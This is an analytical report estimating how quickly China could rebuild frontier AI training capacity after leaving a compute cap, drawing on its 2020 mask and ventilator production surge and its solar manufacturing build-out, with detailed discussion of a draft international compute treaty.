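# China's state-directed build-outs in solar, high-speed rail and pandemic supplies, and what they imply for rebuilding AI training capacity

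## What a compute halt would leave to be rebuilt

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation developers may use to train an AI system, or on the number of AI chips one party may operate together. A halt is a strict cap that stops every party below the frontier, meaning the largest and most capable systems of the day. The United States and China would have to lead any such agreement, because most frontier development happens there, and each would want to know what follows if the other leaves. If Beijing left a halt openly and put the state behind rebuilding, how long would it need to restore the capacity for a frontier training run?

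China's past build-outs varied too much in speed to provide a single rate that one could apply to chips. Chinese factories multiplied their output of face masks within about a month in early 2020. The country built the world's largest high-speed rail network in roughly a decade. Its firms came to dominate solar manufacturing over some twenty years, about 240 times as long as the mask expansion took. These cases may still show what made each build-out quick or slow, and some of those causes may also apply to AI hardware.

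### No such cap is in force

As of early December 2026, no agreement between states limits training compute, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced talks on one. The two governments do have a dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the statements both issued after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. The statements are nearly the same, and both list an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, a further round by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

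Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump used his speech there to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, found no detail on what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the one item with some content, an understanding that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding does not limit how large a model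 anyone may train.

More may come when the two presidents meet at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, but expectations are low. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Washington restricts China's computing power through export controls, and on November 16 the Commerce Department tightened them again, extending them to overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent chips. The United States imposes these controls unilaterally, and China has made no commitment from which it could withdraw.

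### One cap worked out in numbers

What a compute halt would leave to be rebuilt depends on its terms. In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty, written out article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would be the founding members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and they call their numbers best guesses.

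The first limit is on the size of a training run, measured in total FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need prior written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10^23.

Under the second limit, any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. One H100e is the computing power, on paper, of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. In 2025, 16 H100e cost about $500,000. A single CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei builds from 384 of its own AI chips, exceeds the threshold.

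At 8-bit precision an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps half of that in practice, or roughly 10^15 per chip. At that rate, sixteen chips need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so small owners can stay outside the inspections without posing much danger. A data center of 100,000 H100e running as efficiently would reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, so the ceiling holds there only because inspectors are watching.

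The draft agreement leaves data centers and chip plants (fabs) standing. Parties have 120 days to declare their clusters and bring them together. A large data center can stay where it is, remain privately owned, and keep serving existing models to customers. Inspectors would have chips switched off only where they could not verify how the chips were being used. Fabs may keep producing as long as every new chip goes into a declared facility, but production stops where monitoring is not feasible.

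Scher and colleagues clearly wrote their manufacturing rules to guard against a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry under its protection and then leaves. The United States and China must both consent to transfers of chipmaking equipment, after weighing the risk that the recipient will withdraw. The executive council may also cap annual chip production so that no party builds up spare capacity. The rules are stricter for equipment than for chips because a chip lasts a few years, while a fab keeps producing for many.

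Scher and colleagues acknowledge that none of this prevents a state from leaving openly. Inspection can expose a secret violation, but the other parties would have to respond to an announced one with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. Beyond those, they could disrupt the project itself, which would be easier if the chips were consolidated at known sites. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the model for parts of the draft, requires a party to give three months' notice before leaving. A similar clause would lengthen the warning only if the departing state waited until the notice period ended to start work.

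Scher and colleagues discuss how long the work would take only in passing, and without a calculation. If chips and fabs still existed, a country that decided to flout the agreement might get to superintelligence quickly. If the parties had decommissioned both, rebuilding the infrastructure might take a decade or more. They chose to leave chips and fabs in place to preserve the economic value of existing AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

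### Breakout time and rebuild time

Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time from a party's decision to leave a limit until it has the capability the limit was meant to prevent. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was designed to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Negotiators wanted at least a year, up from two or three months, and achieved this by restricting quantities that inspectors could count. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and put about two thirds of its installed centrifuges into monitored storage. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Iran had kept its engineers, plants and centrifuge designs, and by 2022 American officials estimated its breakout time at weeks.

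One commentator applied the idea to AI in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, arguing that a pause should stop AI at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, not at whatever level seems harmless in itself. Such capabilities include AI that improves itself without human help or that enables an attack with biological weapons. The margin is needed because nobody can forecast AI progress well. If the true time turns out to be a third of the estimate, a three-year target still leaves governments one year to react, whereas a one-year target leaves four months.

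In this argument, the chip limit also depends on how strong a model the pause allows. Existing models speed up the development of their successors, so a pause that allows a stronger model would have to allow fewer chips to keep the same breakout time. That seems right, but two to three years is only the desired breakout time, and a negotiator would still have to work out which limits produce it. Physicists could compute this for uranium from the stock of material and the number of centrifuges, but AI has no such formula, and the hardware part of the answer depends on how fast a particular country can build.

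A country's industrial record is mostly evidence about that hardware part. Rebuild time is the part of breakout time spent restoring the hardware, power, software and staff for a frontier training run. The run itself then takes weeks or months, followed by whatever further training, testing and research is needed to get from the new model to the dangerous capability. Destroying the weights of the strongest models (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model) would lengthen these later stages but not rebuild time. Breakout time can therefore be long even when rebuild time is short. If rebuild time is long, breakout time must be long too, at least while large training runs remain the only way to reach the capability.

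The amount to be rebuilt may also shrink during a halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, a task that needs 100,000 chips at the start of a halt would need about 11,000 two years later. They would ban the research behind such gains for this reason. No one knows how well such a ban would hold, and a party planning to leave the agreement would have good reason to keep its researchers working on better methods.

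### What training capacity consists of

An AI chip begins with the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. The most advanced dies come almost entirely from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which prints their patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the die, feeds it data quickly enough for training. Two or three companies dominate the HBM market. Packaging then joins the die and memory on a common base through thousands of very fine connections. A shortage at any of these steps holds up the finished chip.

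Chips must constantly exchange results during training, so a cluster of thousands needs a fast network to link them. It also needs a building with heavy cooling and a large power supply. 100,000 H100e with their supporting equipment draw well over 100 megawatts. Software written for that type of chip has to divide the work and restart it when parts fail, and the cluster needs people who have run such a job before. Scher and colleagues put the number of people worldwide who could contribute to frontier research in the thousands or tens of thousands. China has some of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the draft's ceiling.

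Imports would probably stop on the day of an open withdrawal, if they had not stopped before. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under license. Bessent told CNBC that China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind". He was defending the American curbs at the time, so his estimate deserves somewhat less weight. KJZZ reported that Trump drew the opposite conclusion the same day, saying that if America does not sell chips to China, the Chinese will make their own. After a withdrawal, new chips would have to come from Chinese plants, above all those that supply Huawei.

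How much of this chain China would have to restore depends on what the halt had done to it. Four starting points cover most of the possibilities.

| Starting point | What China would still have | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sealed in place | Chips, buildings, power and most of the network | Remove seals and restrictions, test the cluster, replace failed parts |
| Chips dispersed | Working chips in many small groups | Find a site with enough power, move the chips there, build the network |
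| Chips removed or destroyed | Fabs, buildings and power | Manufacture new chips and memory, then assemble them |
| Fabs shut as well | Engineers, designs, perhaps some buildings | Restore the fabs and their equipment, then manufacture |

The first two starting points call for reassembly, which means bringing existing chips back into one working cluster. The MIRI draft would put China close to the first, and in some respects ahead of it, since many of the chips would be running and their operators would be at work. Two provisions could slow a restart. The draft would let inspectors restrict the bandwidth between chips, so that a cluster can answer users' questions but cannot train a large model, and require devices that let the executive council switch chips off remotely. The delay would depend on whether Chinese engineers could remove these controls, and Scher and colleagues describe on-chip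 controls that could withstand a state's efforts as still some years away. After a halt of five or six years, many of the chips would be obsolete or broken, which would move China closer to the third starting point even if no one had destroyed anything.

The draft gathers chips into fewer places because inspectors can cover a few large sites more easily than many small ones. This makes cheating harder, but it also makes an open restart easier. A cap on how many chips a party may operate together, with no limit on how many it owns, would disperse them instead.

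If the chips are gone, China would have to make new ones, and the monthly output of its fabs would limit how fast it could rebuild. The decade that Scher and colleagues mention applies to the last row of the table, and they meant it for countries in general. China might be faster because it has a chip industry and the engineers who built it, but it might be slower than a country with access to ASML's machines. Mask factories, solar plants and railways all involved making new things on a large scale, so they are relevant mainly to these two harder starting points and provide little evidence about how fast someone could switch a sealed data center back on.

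### How the Chinese state directs a build-out

China's five-year plans, drafted by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, set national priorities. The current one runs from 2026 to 2030. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which supervises manufacturing, adds plans for single industries. Few of these plans order a private firm to make anything, but banks, ministries and mayors read them to learn what the central government will finance and approve, and they act on it, often with more zeal than the planners intended. The NDRC also approves large investment projects, so it can approve favored ones first.

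The central government can give orders more directly to the central state-owned enterprises, large firms that it owns and supervises through its state-assets commission, SASAC. They include the grid companies, the big power generators, the telecom carriers and the main construction groups. The Communist Party chooses their leaders, and managers who ignore instructions risk their careers. Through these firms, the government could direct most of the construction and electricity supply that a rebuild would need. It has less direct control over chip production. Huawei formally belongs to its employees, and SMIC, the leading Chinese contract chipmaker, has large state shareholders but no controlling owner, although neither firm could easily refuse a request from Beijing.

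State banks supply the credit. The China Development Bank exists to finance government priorities, and the state holds a majority in the largest commercial banks. These lenders can accept longer terms, lower returns and weaker borrowers than a private bank would, so a firm with political backing need not wait for investors. Credit speeds up steps such as pouring concrete or ordering a second production line, but it doesn't help a firm get a machine whose only manufacturer is barred from exporting it to China.

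A guaranteed purchase removes a different risk, that of building a plant and finding no buyers. The state promises to buy the output or fixes its price in advance, so firms can expand before demand is certain. The promise can come from a ministry or through state firms. When the telecom carriers fill their data centers with servers built on Chinese chips, they give the makers of those chips a market they might not have won in open competition with Nvidia. After a withdrawal, the state itself would be the customer, so there would be little doubt about demand.

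Local governments do much of the actual spending. Provinces and cities offer cheap land, tax rebates and discounted electricity, and sometimes they buy shares in the company, as Hefei did when it helped finance a plant for the display maker BOE in 2008. Officials compete for investment because growth helps their careers. This competition builds capacity quickly, but a dozen cities back the same industry and many of the plants later stand idle. For products that can be shipped anywhere, such as solar panels, the duplication mostly just wastes money. It is a bigger problem for data centers, because a frontier training run needs its chips on one site or a few closely linked ones, and small clusters scattered across a dozen cities don't meet that need.

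## Masks and ventilators in 2020

The Covid-19 outbreak led Beijing to use nearly all of these instruments at once, on products far simpler than a chip. In late January 2020, hospitals in Wuhan were severely short of masks, and many mask factories had closed for the Lunar New Year. By the end of February, officials were reporting that mask output had risen twelvefold in four weeks. The figure is probably about right, but it is measured from a holiday low, and many of the masks were not medical grade. Chinese makers could not expand production of the most sophisticated ventilators in the same way, because they could not get enough imported parts.

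### From 10 million to 116 million a day

*China's daily mask output exceeds 110m units* (2020), from the state news agency Xinhua, puts normal output at about 20 million masks a day, half of the world's total. ChinaFile's *Why Can't You Buy a Mask?* gives about 10 million a day for 2019. Both may be right if the 20 million was capacity, since factories rarely produce as much as they can. On February 2, 2020, the industry ministry (MIIT) announced that output had passed 10 million a day and that producers had reopened 60% of their capacity (Xinhua, *Mask production in China resumes 60% capacity*, 2020). By February 10 the reopened share was above 76% (Xinhua, *Production of medical, daily necessities recovering steadily in China*, 2020). Daily output reached 55 million on February 22, according to China Daily's *Daily supply of face masks continues surge*, and 116 million on February 29.

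The NDRC put capacity at the end of February at 110 million masks a day, which China Daily gave as 5.2 times the level of February 1. That means the industry started the month with capacity for about 21 million masks a day and was using a little less than half of it. Reopening every idle plant would have added some 11 million masks a day, while daily output rose by 106 million. Nearly all the rest of the increase needed new or converted lines. Output rose to about five and a half times normal capacity, which is a fairer measure of what the country built that month than the twelvefold rise in output.

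Reported output was higher than reported capacity. CGTN's *China produces over 110 million face masks a day amid COVID-19* (2020) quotes the NDRC as saying that production had exceeded "the planned capacity", but this does not explain how. The capacity figures were most likely based on ordinary working hours. China Labour Bulletin's *China's mask production goes from boom to bust* (2020) describes how Shengguang Group, a private mask maker in Henan province, went from one shift a day to four. In a late February briefing covered by China Daily, an NDRC official put "production capability" at 110% of the normal level. Output was already almost three times what it had been when the holiday ended, so he was probably referring to how heavily the plants were being used.

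On February 25, China made 76 million masks with a rated capacity of 72 million, and the excess came from ordinary, non-medical masks. Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 70 million units* (2020) reports that about 30 million of the masks were medical, from lines with a capacity of 32 million. That leaves roughly 46 million ordinary masks from lines rated at 40 million. Medical lines ran slightly below capacity, perhaps because filter material was short.

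The well-known figure of 116 million masks a day combines ordinary masks, medical masks and N95s, the close-fitting respirators that also stop fine particles, according to China Daily's *Daily production, output of masks both top 110 million* (2020). The NDRC described 72 million a day as basically meeting demand, but OECD's *The face mask global value chain in the COVID‑19 outbreak* cites an estimate that China's health, manufacturing and transport workers alone would need 240 million a day.

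Mask output kept growing after February, but its later peak is harder to pin down. The State Council Information Office's *Fighting COVID-19* (2020), the government's white paper on the epidemic, reports that daily output of medical masks other than N95s rose from 5.86 million in early February to 200 million by the end of April. Other accounts treat the 200 million figure as the total for all masks, including *Deglobalization, reconfiguration, or business as usual?*, an academic paper that gives it as daily output in the summer. The true total must have been several times higher. China exported 70.6 billion masks between March 1 and May 31, according to white-paper figures quoted in The Low Down's *China exported more than 70 billion masks in 3 months*. If March output stayed below 200 million a day, roughly the OECD's estimate, factories must have shipped about a billion a day in April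 and May.

### Reopening, buying and converting

The government first had to get existing plants running during an extended holiday, while much of the workforce was stuck in other provinces. It told factories to work at full capacity and helped them obtain raw materials and transport. Local officials chartered buses, trains and planes to bring migrant workers back. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020) describes the government as having nationalized control of the production and distribution of medical supplies in early February. Beijing decided where masks went, although the factories kept their owners.

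The Chinese government bought all masks ordered in January and February, the OECD found, and exports resumed only in March. Foreign firms with Chinese factories, such as 3M and Honeywell, could not ship abroad either. For manufacturers, this worked much like a short purchase guarantee, though it evidently did not cover the tens of thousands of firms that entered the market in April.

Cheap credit probably mattered less. China Daily reported that the NDRC offered mask makers reduced-interest loans and cheaper electricity and gas. But a mask machine cost only 100,000 to 200,000 yuan ($14,000 to $28,000) before the outbreak, according to Global Voices' *While industry booms, China's 'mask diplomacy' stumbles on quality concerns* (2020). A modest firm could pay that without borrowing from a state bank. Regulators also set up an emergency licensing procedure for medical products so that newcomers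 could sell to hospitals without waiting out the normal review.

Most of the new supply came from factories that had been making something else. According to the OECD, they could switch because carmakers and many other manufacturers already use ultrasonic welding, which joins a surgical mask's three or more layers of fabric, and diaper makers already handle similar fabrics. The carmaker BYD, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, the baby-goods maker DaddyBaby and a joint venture between the carmakers SAIC and General Motors each reached more than a million masks a day. In Guangzhou, a producer of diapers and sanitary napkins converted one line to make 1,000 masks a minute, or 1.4 million a day if it never stopped. Beijing's city government chose the cheaper option of refitting 23 old lines, which together made 80,000 masks an hour, China Daily reported.

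A line of that speed was exceptional. Lines usually make 35 to 200 masks a minute, so the 89 million a day of capacity that China added in February equals the output of roughly 300 to 1,800 ordinary lines running around the clock. At pre-outbreak prices, the machines for even the higher number would have cost at most 360 million yuan, or about $50 million. That investment was small by the standards of almost any other industry, which explains much of how quickly China added the capacity.

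Imports helped in the worst weeks. According to ChinaFile, China imported 730 million masks between January 24 and February 11, or 38 million a day. Its own factories made 570 million in the 20 days up to February 22. For much of the emergency, the country was getting more masks from abroad than from its own factories. A state leaving a compute cap could not expect similar help from chip imports.

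### The filter layer

Converted factories soon ran into a shortage of meltblown fabric, the middle layer that does the filtering. To make it, a plant melts polypropylene, a plastic, and blows it into very fine fibers that settle in a random web. It then charges the web electrically so the fibers attract passing particles. Polypropylene is plentiful, but the extruders and spinning systems are expensive, and only a limited number of companies worldwide had them. The OECD found that this fabric, much more than mask assembly, was holding back potential new producers.

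The government relied on central state-owned enterprises for meltblown fabric. In figures published by China's State Council, SASAC reported that these companies had doubled their output in half a month to 42.5 tons a day. It expected more than 70 tons a day once 20 new lines reached full capacity in April. The largest contribution, 30 tons a day, came from CHTC Jiahua, a fabric maker that switched its existing lines to meltblown. SASAC estimated that a ton is enough for about a million masks.

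The oil company Sinopec, already a major supplier of polypropylene, had to build its meltblown lines from scratch. It launched its plan on February 24, and the first line started on March 6 in a converted warehouse at its Yanshan plant in Beijing. Sinopec (2020) said that this had taken 12 days, two fewer than planned, and that a 10,000-ton factory normally takes about half a year. The comparison somewhat overstates Sinopec's speed, because Yanshan was to make 4 to 6 tons of meltblown a day, or only about 1,500 to 2,200 tons a year. (Sinopec also rated the site at 14,400 tons, but that is more than it later claimed for all its meltblown lines together, so the number presumably includes other fabrics.) The project also had an existing warehouse, resin from next door and a state-owned machinery group as a partner.

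Even so, Sinopec quickly built 12 more lines at Yizheng in Jiangsu province, starting the last of them in May, 76 days after the launch. The full set of 16 lines cost the company 300 million yuan, or about $42 million. CGTN's *Sinopec builds up world's largest mask material production base* put the expected capacity at 37 tons a day, including 7 tons from joint ventures. Sinopec had originally planned to build eight lines at Yizheng and finish them by mid-April.

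The only national figure is a rough estimate by Bob McIlvaine, an American market researcher. In a news article preserved by News Sniffer, he put China's filter fabric capacity at 150 tons a day, five times the level before the outbreak and enough for about 150 million masks. If Chinese factories were really shipping a billion masks a day in April and May, either fabric capacity had grown far beyond his estimate or a great many masks had a poor filter layer or none. Both are likely, given how much fake fabric was on the market.

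N95 masks are harder to make than disposable masks, and China produced far fewer of them. By Sinopec's figures, 4 tons of fabric make 1.2 million N95s, while 6 tons make 6 million disposable masks, so each N95 uses more than three times as much fabric. The fabric also has to filter better, which takes more advanced machines. N95 output reached 1.66 million on February 29, or 1.4% of all masks made that day.

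How fast N95 output had grown depends on which official figure is used for early February. MIIT gave 600,000 a day for February 2, which makes the increase less than threefold. The NDRC's figures imply a much lower starting point. Xinhua's *China's N95 masks daily output tops 1.07m pieces* (2020) puts output on February 24 at 4.7 times that of February 1, which implies about 230,000 on the earlier date. Another NDRC comparison implies 107,000 for February 2, and the white paper gives 130,000 medical N95s a day in early February. MIIT may have included industrial N95s, which protect workers from dust, but no official seems to have reconciled the numbers. The lower figures imply that N95 output grew seven- to fifteenfold in a month, about as fast as output of ordinary masks.

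China's N95 capacity passed 3.4 million a day by April 5, according to Xinhua's *China expands medical supply output, export* (2020), and output exceeded 5 million a day by the end of the month. China was able to expand production even though N95s are harder to make, because Chinese firms could also make the better fabric once they had the equipment.

### What trade data can confirm

Nearly all of the February figures come from the Chinese government, which was responsible for the results. Trade data provide a partial check because importers keep their own records. Bown (2022), in *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy*, used Chinese, European and American customs data to track trade in protective equipment through the year. China's exports of masks and respirators were 12.5% lower by volume in the first quarter of 2020 than a year earlier.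 In April they were almost double the pre-pandemic level, and from April to December they were 130% above the same months of 2019.

This is consistent with a large increase in production during February and March, but it can't confirm that output reached 116 million masks on a particular day, because almost none of those masks left the country. It also can't show which measures worked. Bown points out that an export restriction, a surge in Chinese demand and a factory shutdown would each have reduced exports in the same way, and that separating them would require detailed production data that nobody had published.

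The 130% growth, which looks far too small beside the official mask counts, is growth in the weight of a customs category that also includes textile goods unrelated to the pandemic. If trade in those goods stayed flat, trade in masks must have grown by much more than 130%.

Export value is a better test. By Bown's count, China's exports of masks and respirators rose from $5.4 billion in 2019 to $53.8 billion in 2020. Xinhua's *China exports over 224 billion masks to assist global COVID-19 fight* (2021) reported that Chinese customs counted 224.2 billion exported masks from March to December. Bloomberg's *China Made 40 Face Masks for Every Person Around The World* gives their value as $52 billion, which works out to 23 cents each. Mowbray's *Trending in China* (2020) reports that export prices fell from 65 cents to between 17 and 20 cents by July, so a 23-cent average is about what those prices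 would suggest.

Import data show the same surge. Germany bought about 6 billion euros' worth of masks in 2020, almost all from China, including 3.5 billion euros' worth in April and May, according to Destatis' *Imports of protective face masks from China for almost 6 billion euros* (2021). OECD's *Supply chains at work helping the world fight COVID-19* found that American mask imports rose more than fifteenfold in both value and volume. The later expansion was therefore real, and probably larger than the white paper's figure of 200 million a day suggests. But only 65 billion of the exported masks, or 29%, were for medical use.

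### Bad masks and empty factories

The supply of usable masks grew more slowly than total mask output. Fung and Wang (2021) spoke to a Hong Kong mask maker who bought his own filter tester and found that about 80% of his suppliers were sending him faulty material. Shengguang went from 300,000 masks a day to about six million with help from the industry ministry (MIIT) and local governments. Its managers brought in contractors who set up their own machines in an old warehouse. China Labour Bulletin, a labor rights group, reported that the masks were poor and the work was unsafe. It also found that customers returned substandard masks from many hastily converted lines.

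Complaints from abroad soon became a diplomatic problem, and Beijing tightened its export rules twice within two weeks. China Daily's *Nation helping meet global demand for medical supplies* reported that exporters of masks, test kits and ventilators had to show extra documents at customs from April 1. On April 10 the government added quality controls on a range of medical supplies. Bown thinks officials feared that a few bad producers would ruin the whole industry's reputation. Customs officers stopped 33 million unlicensed medical items in April. The controls do not seem to have slowed the trade much, since exports kept rising.

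High prices had meanwhile attracted far more producers than the market could support. Over 73,000 companies registered as mask makers in the first half of 2020, more than 36,000 of them in April alone, according to *China's once-booming mask makers struggle after price drop*. Not all of them can have made masks. Meltblown fabric had cost at least 400,000 yuan a ton at the height of the shortage, but by early June, less than a month after Sinopec opened its sixteenth line, prices had fallen sharply. Yicai Global's *China's Face Mask Fabric, Machinery Prices Slump Amid Supply Glut* reported that low-grade fabric was selling for less than 10,000 yuan a ton and that mask machines that had fetched up to a million yuan were on offer for 200,000.

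Mask factories closed almost as quickly as they had opened. China Labour Bulletin recorded nine strikes and protests over closures and unpaid wages at mask factories between the start of May and early July. Bai Yu, the head of an industry association, told Global Times that China at one point had capacity for ten times the world's demand, and that up to 90% of mask factories had shut in the second half of 2020. His estimates are rough, and he was speaking for producers who wanted sympathy, but it is clear enough that China overbuilt and that many factories closed. A government that wants capacity urgently may accept this waste, which was cheap in the case of masks. It would be harder to accept in an industry whose machines cost a thousand times as much.

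### Ventilators and their imported parts

Headline ventilator figures often combine invasive and non-invasive machines, which makes China's performance look better than it was. Invasive ventilators, used for the most serious cases, push air through a tube in the windpipe. Non-invasive ones work through a mask and are generally simpler to build. MIIT announced through China's State Council that major producers had supplied 27,000 ventilators by March 29, but only about 3,000 were invasive. Another 1,700 invasive machines had gone abroad since March 19, and foreign buyers had ordered some 20,000 ventilators.

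China had 21 makers of invasive ventilators. Eight held the certificate needed to sell in Europe, and together they produced 2,200 machines a week, about a fifth of world output, according to Caixin's *Export Backlogs Grow for Chinese Ventilator-Makers* (2020). At that rate, filling the foreign orders alone would have taken nine weeks. Mindray, one of the larger firms, already had a backlog into the third quarter.

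An order from Beijing could do little to raise ventilator output. According to Caixin's *China Can't Make All the World's Ventilators, Industrial Ministry Says* (2020), MIIT official Huang Libin blamed a shortage of core components that foreign suppliers had not shipped. His colleague Chen Kelong said that converting other plants could not massively expand production in the short term and would be difficult even in the longer term. Officials had good reason to lower foreign expectations that week, but manufacturers gave the same account. An executive at Aeonmed, a large producer, told Caixin that many components have narrow specifications, take long to develop and come from only a few suppliers. Many of those suppliers were abroad, where the pandemic had closed factories and grounded flights.

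Chinese carmakers were by then making masks by the million, and Chai (2020), in *Pandemic breathes new life into medical business*, quotes Zhang Yi, an analyst at the consultancy iiMedia Research, on whether they could also make ventilators. Zhang thought a carmaker's workshop could be made clean enough, but he saw the main obstacles as the scattered supply chain, the rigorous testing and approval, and the need to share intellectual property. *The mutual constraints of states and global value chains during COVID-19* similarly concludes that the location of production and the complexity of the product limit state policy on protective equipment, even for strong states in a crisis.

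Chai writes that China made some 15,000 ventilators in February 2020, as many as in all of 2019, but gives no source and does not say which types the number covers. Most must have been the simpler, non-invasive kind, so the figure conflicts less with the account above than it seems to. Chinese hospitals had received only about 3,000 invasive machines by the end of March, so even if all of those were made in February, around 12,000 of the 15,000 were non-invasive.

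The 2019 figure is even more doubtful. At 2,200 a week, the eight certified firms would make about 114,000 invasive ventilators a year. If the whole industry had made only 15,000 ventilators of every kind in 2019, production of invasive ventilators, the hardest kind to make, would have grown more than sevenfold by March, when the ministry was saying that a shortage of parts prevented a large expansion. The 2019 figure probably counts a narrower class of machine than the February one, so it is not good evidence that China multiplied its ventilator output by twelve.

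Output rose later. China exported 96,700 ventilators between March and May and 271,000 in the whole of 2020, though these totals again do not separate the two types. Foreign suppliers had gone back to work and were willing to sell the missing parts, not all of which Chinese firms had learned to make within a few months. If China withdrew from a compute cap and needed high-bandwidth memory, it could not count on foreign suppliers being willing to sell or on their governments allowing it.

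## Solar manufacturing since the early 2000s

Chinese solar firms at first relied on foreign machines, much as the country's ventilator makers relied on foreign parts, but no one stopped the solar firms from buying the machines. They also exported nearly everything they made. Two decades later, plants in China produce almost nine in ten of the world's solar cells.

### From quartz to panels

A solar panel starts as quartz or another mineral that contains silicon. Refineries turn it into polysilicon, which is almost pure silicon. The next plant melts the polysilicon, lets it solidify into ingots and slices them into thin wafers. A cell factory treats the wafers so that they turn light into electricity, and a module factory wires the cells together and seals them into a panel. Canary Media's *China owns the solar supply chain, jeopardizing the energy transition* cites an estimate that panels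 of this type make up 95% of world production.

Electricity accounts for over 40% of the cost of making polysilicon and nearly 20% for ingots and wafers because these steps need high, precise temperatures, according to *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*, a 2022 International Energy Agency analysis. Cell and module factories need more workers than these earlier steps. The industry measures everything after polysilicon by the power rating of the finished panels, usually in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts.

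*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) found that the output of Chinese solar firms grew by 76% a year between 2004 and 2013. At that rate, output doubles every 15 months and grows about 160-fold in nine years. Growth then slowed. Chinese plants had the capacity to make about 70 GW of panels a year in 2013 and made 620 GW in 2025, which implies a doubling time of just under four years. The true doubling time is probably somewhat shorter, since few plants can have been running at full capacity in 2013.

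Estimates of China's share of the world solar market vary with what they count. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025) puts the share at almost nothing in 2005, 60% in 2013 and 80% in 2020. The Financial Times article *Chinese firms' market share gains driven by subsidies, says OECD* gives 14% in 2005 and 87% in 2024, but its figures come from a sample of large companies, which may explain the higher starting point.

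The IEA reported that China's share exceeded 80% at every stage of solar manufacturing in 2021, but *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* (Nahm 2023) gives 75% for modules. Nahm's breakdown is probably more exact, because Chinese companies had by then also set up production in Malaysia and Vietnam. For 2025, the *China 2025 Country Update* from the IEA's solar power research program (IEA-PVPS) gives output figures from the Chinese industry association, CPIA. CPIA's figure for world cell output, 757 GW, appears in TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* and puts China's share at 87%.

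| Year | Capacity or output in China | China's share of the world | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Very small | Near zero | Gentile and colleagues |
| 2013 | Capacity for about 70 GW of panels a year | 60% of cells | Banares-Sanchez and colleagues; Gentile and colleagues |
| 2019 | | 63% of panels | Banares-Sanchez and colleagues |
| 2021 | | 97% of wafers, 85% of cells, 75% of modules | Nahm |
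| 2025 | Output of 1.3 million tons of polysilicon, 680 GW of wafers, 660 GW of cells, 620 GW of modules | 87% of cells | IEA-PVPS; TaiyangNews |

Production of wafers, cells and modules moved to China before production of polysilicon did. China led in the first three by 2010, according to Canary Media, only about five years after it had made hardly any cells. Its hold on polysilicon grew over the dozen years to 2022, according to Cipher News' *China dominates solar-power supply chain*. Polysilicon was still the bottleneck in 2021, when its price quadrupled even though the world had at least twice the wafer, cell and module capacity it needed.

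China's early solar factories bought their machines from America and Europe, but by 2022 the world's ten largest suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment were all in China. Chinese firms thus took up to twenty years to replace the foreign machines, and during that time they could freely buy them, take them apart and learn from them.

### Foreign customers and foreign machines

Most of China's early solar firms were private, and their founders were often scientists who had trained abroad, many at the University of New South Wales in Australia. According to Nahm, they returned to their hometowns and set up companies with government funding. Much of the technology they needed came built into the machines they imported, so they could start production without developing the core processes themselves. Chinese laboratories still lagged behind foreign ones, but by 2007 Chinese-made panels were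 at least as efficient as competitors' panels.

Chinese solar firms also relied on foreign customers, exporting more than 90% of their output before 2009, while buyers in China installed less than 2% of it. Germany and other European countries paid feed-in tariffs, which are guaranteed above-market prices for solar power, so panels were worth buying long before they could compete with coal. For years, these tariffs gave Chinese manufacturers something close to the purchase guarantee that Beijing gave mask makers in 2020.

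City governments gave solar firms land, tax breaks and cash. Wuxi, near Shanghai, backed the panel maker Suntech, and Xinyu, a much smaller inland city, backed the wafer maker LDK. But Banares-Sanchez and colleagues date the first city regulation granting a solar subsidy to 2007, when the industry had already been growing rapidly for several years. Although cities had helped individual firms informally before then, the timing suggests that the engineers, the machines and the German customers mattered more at the start than any published subsidy.

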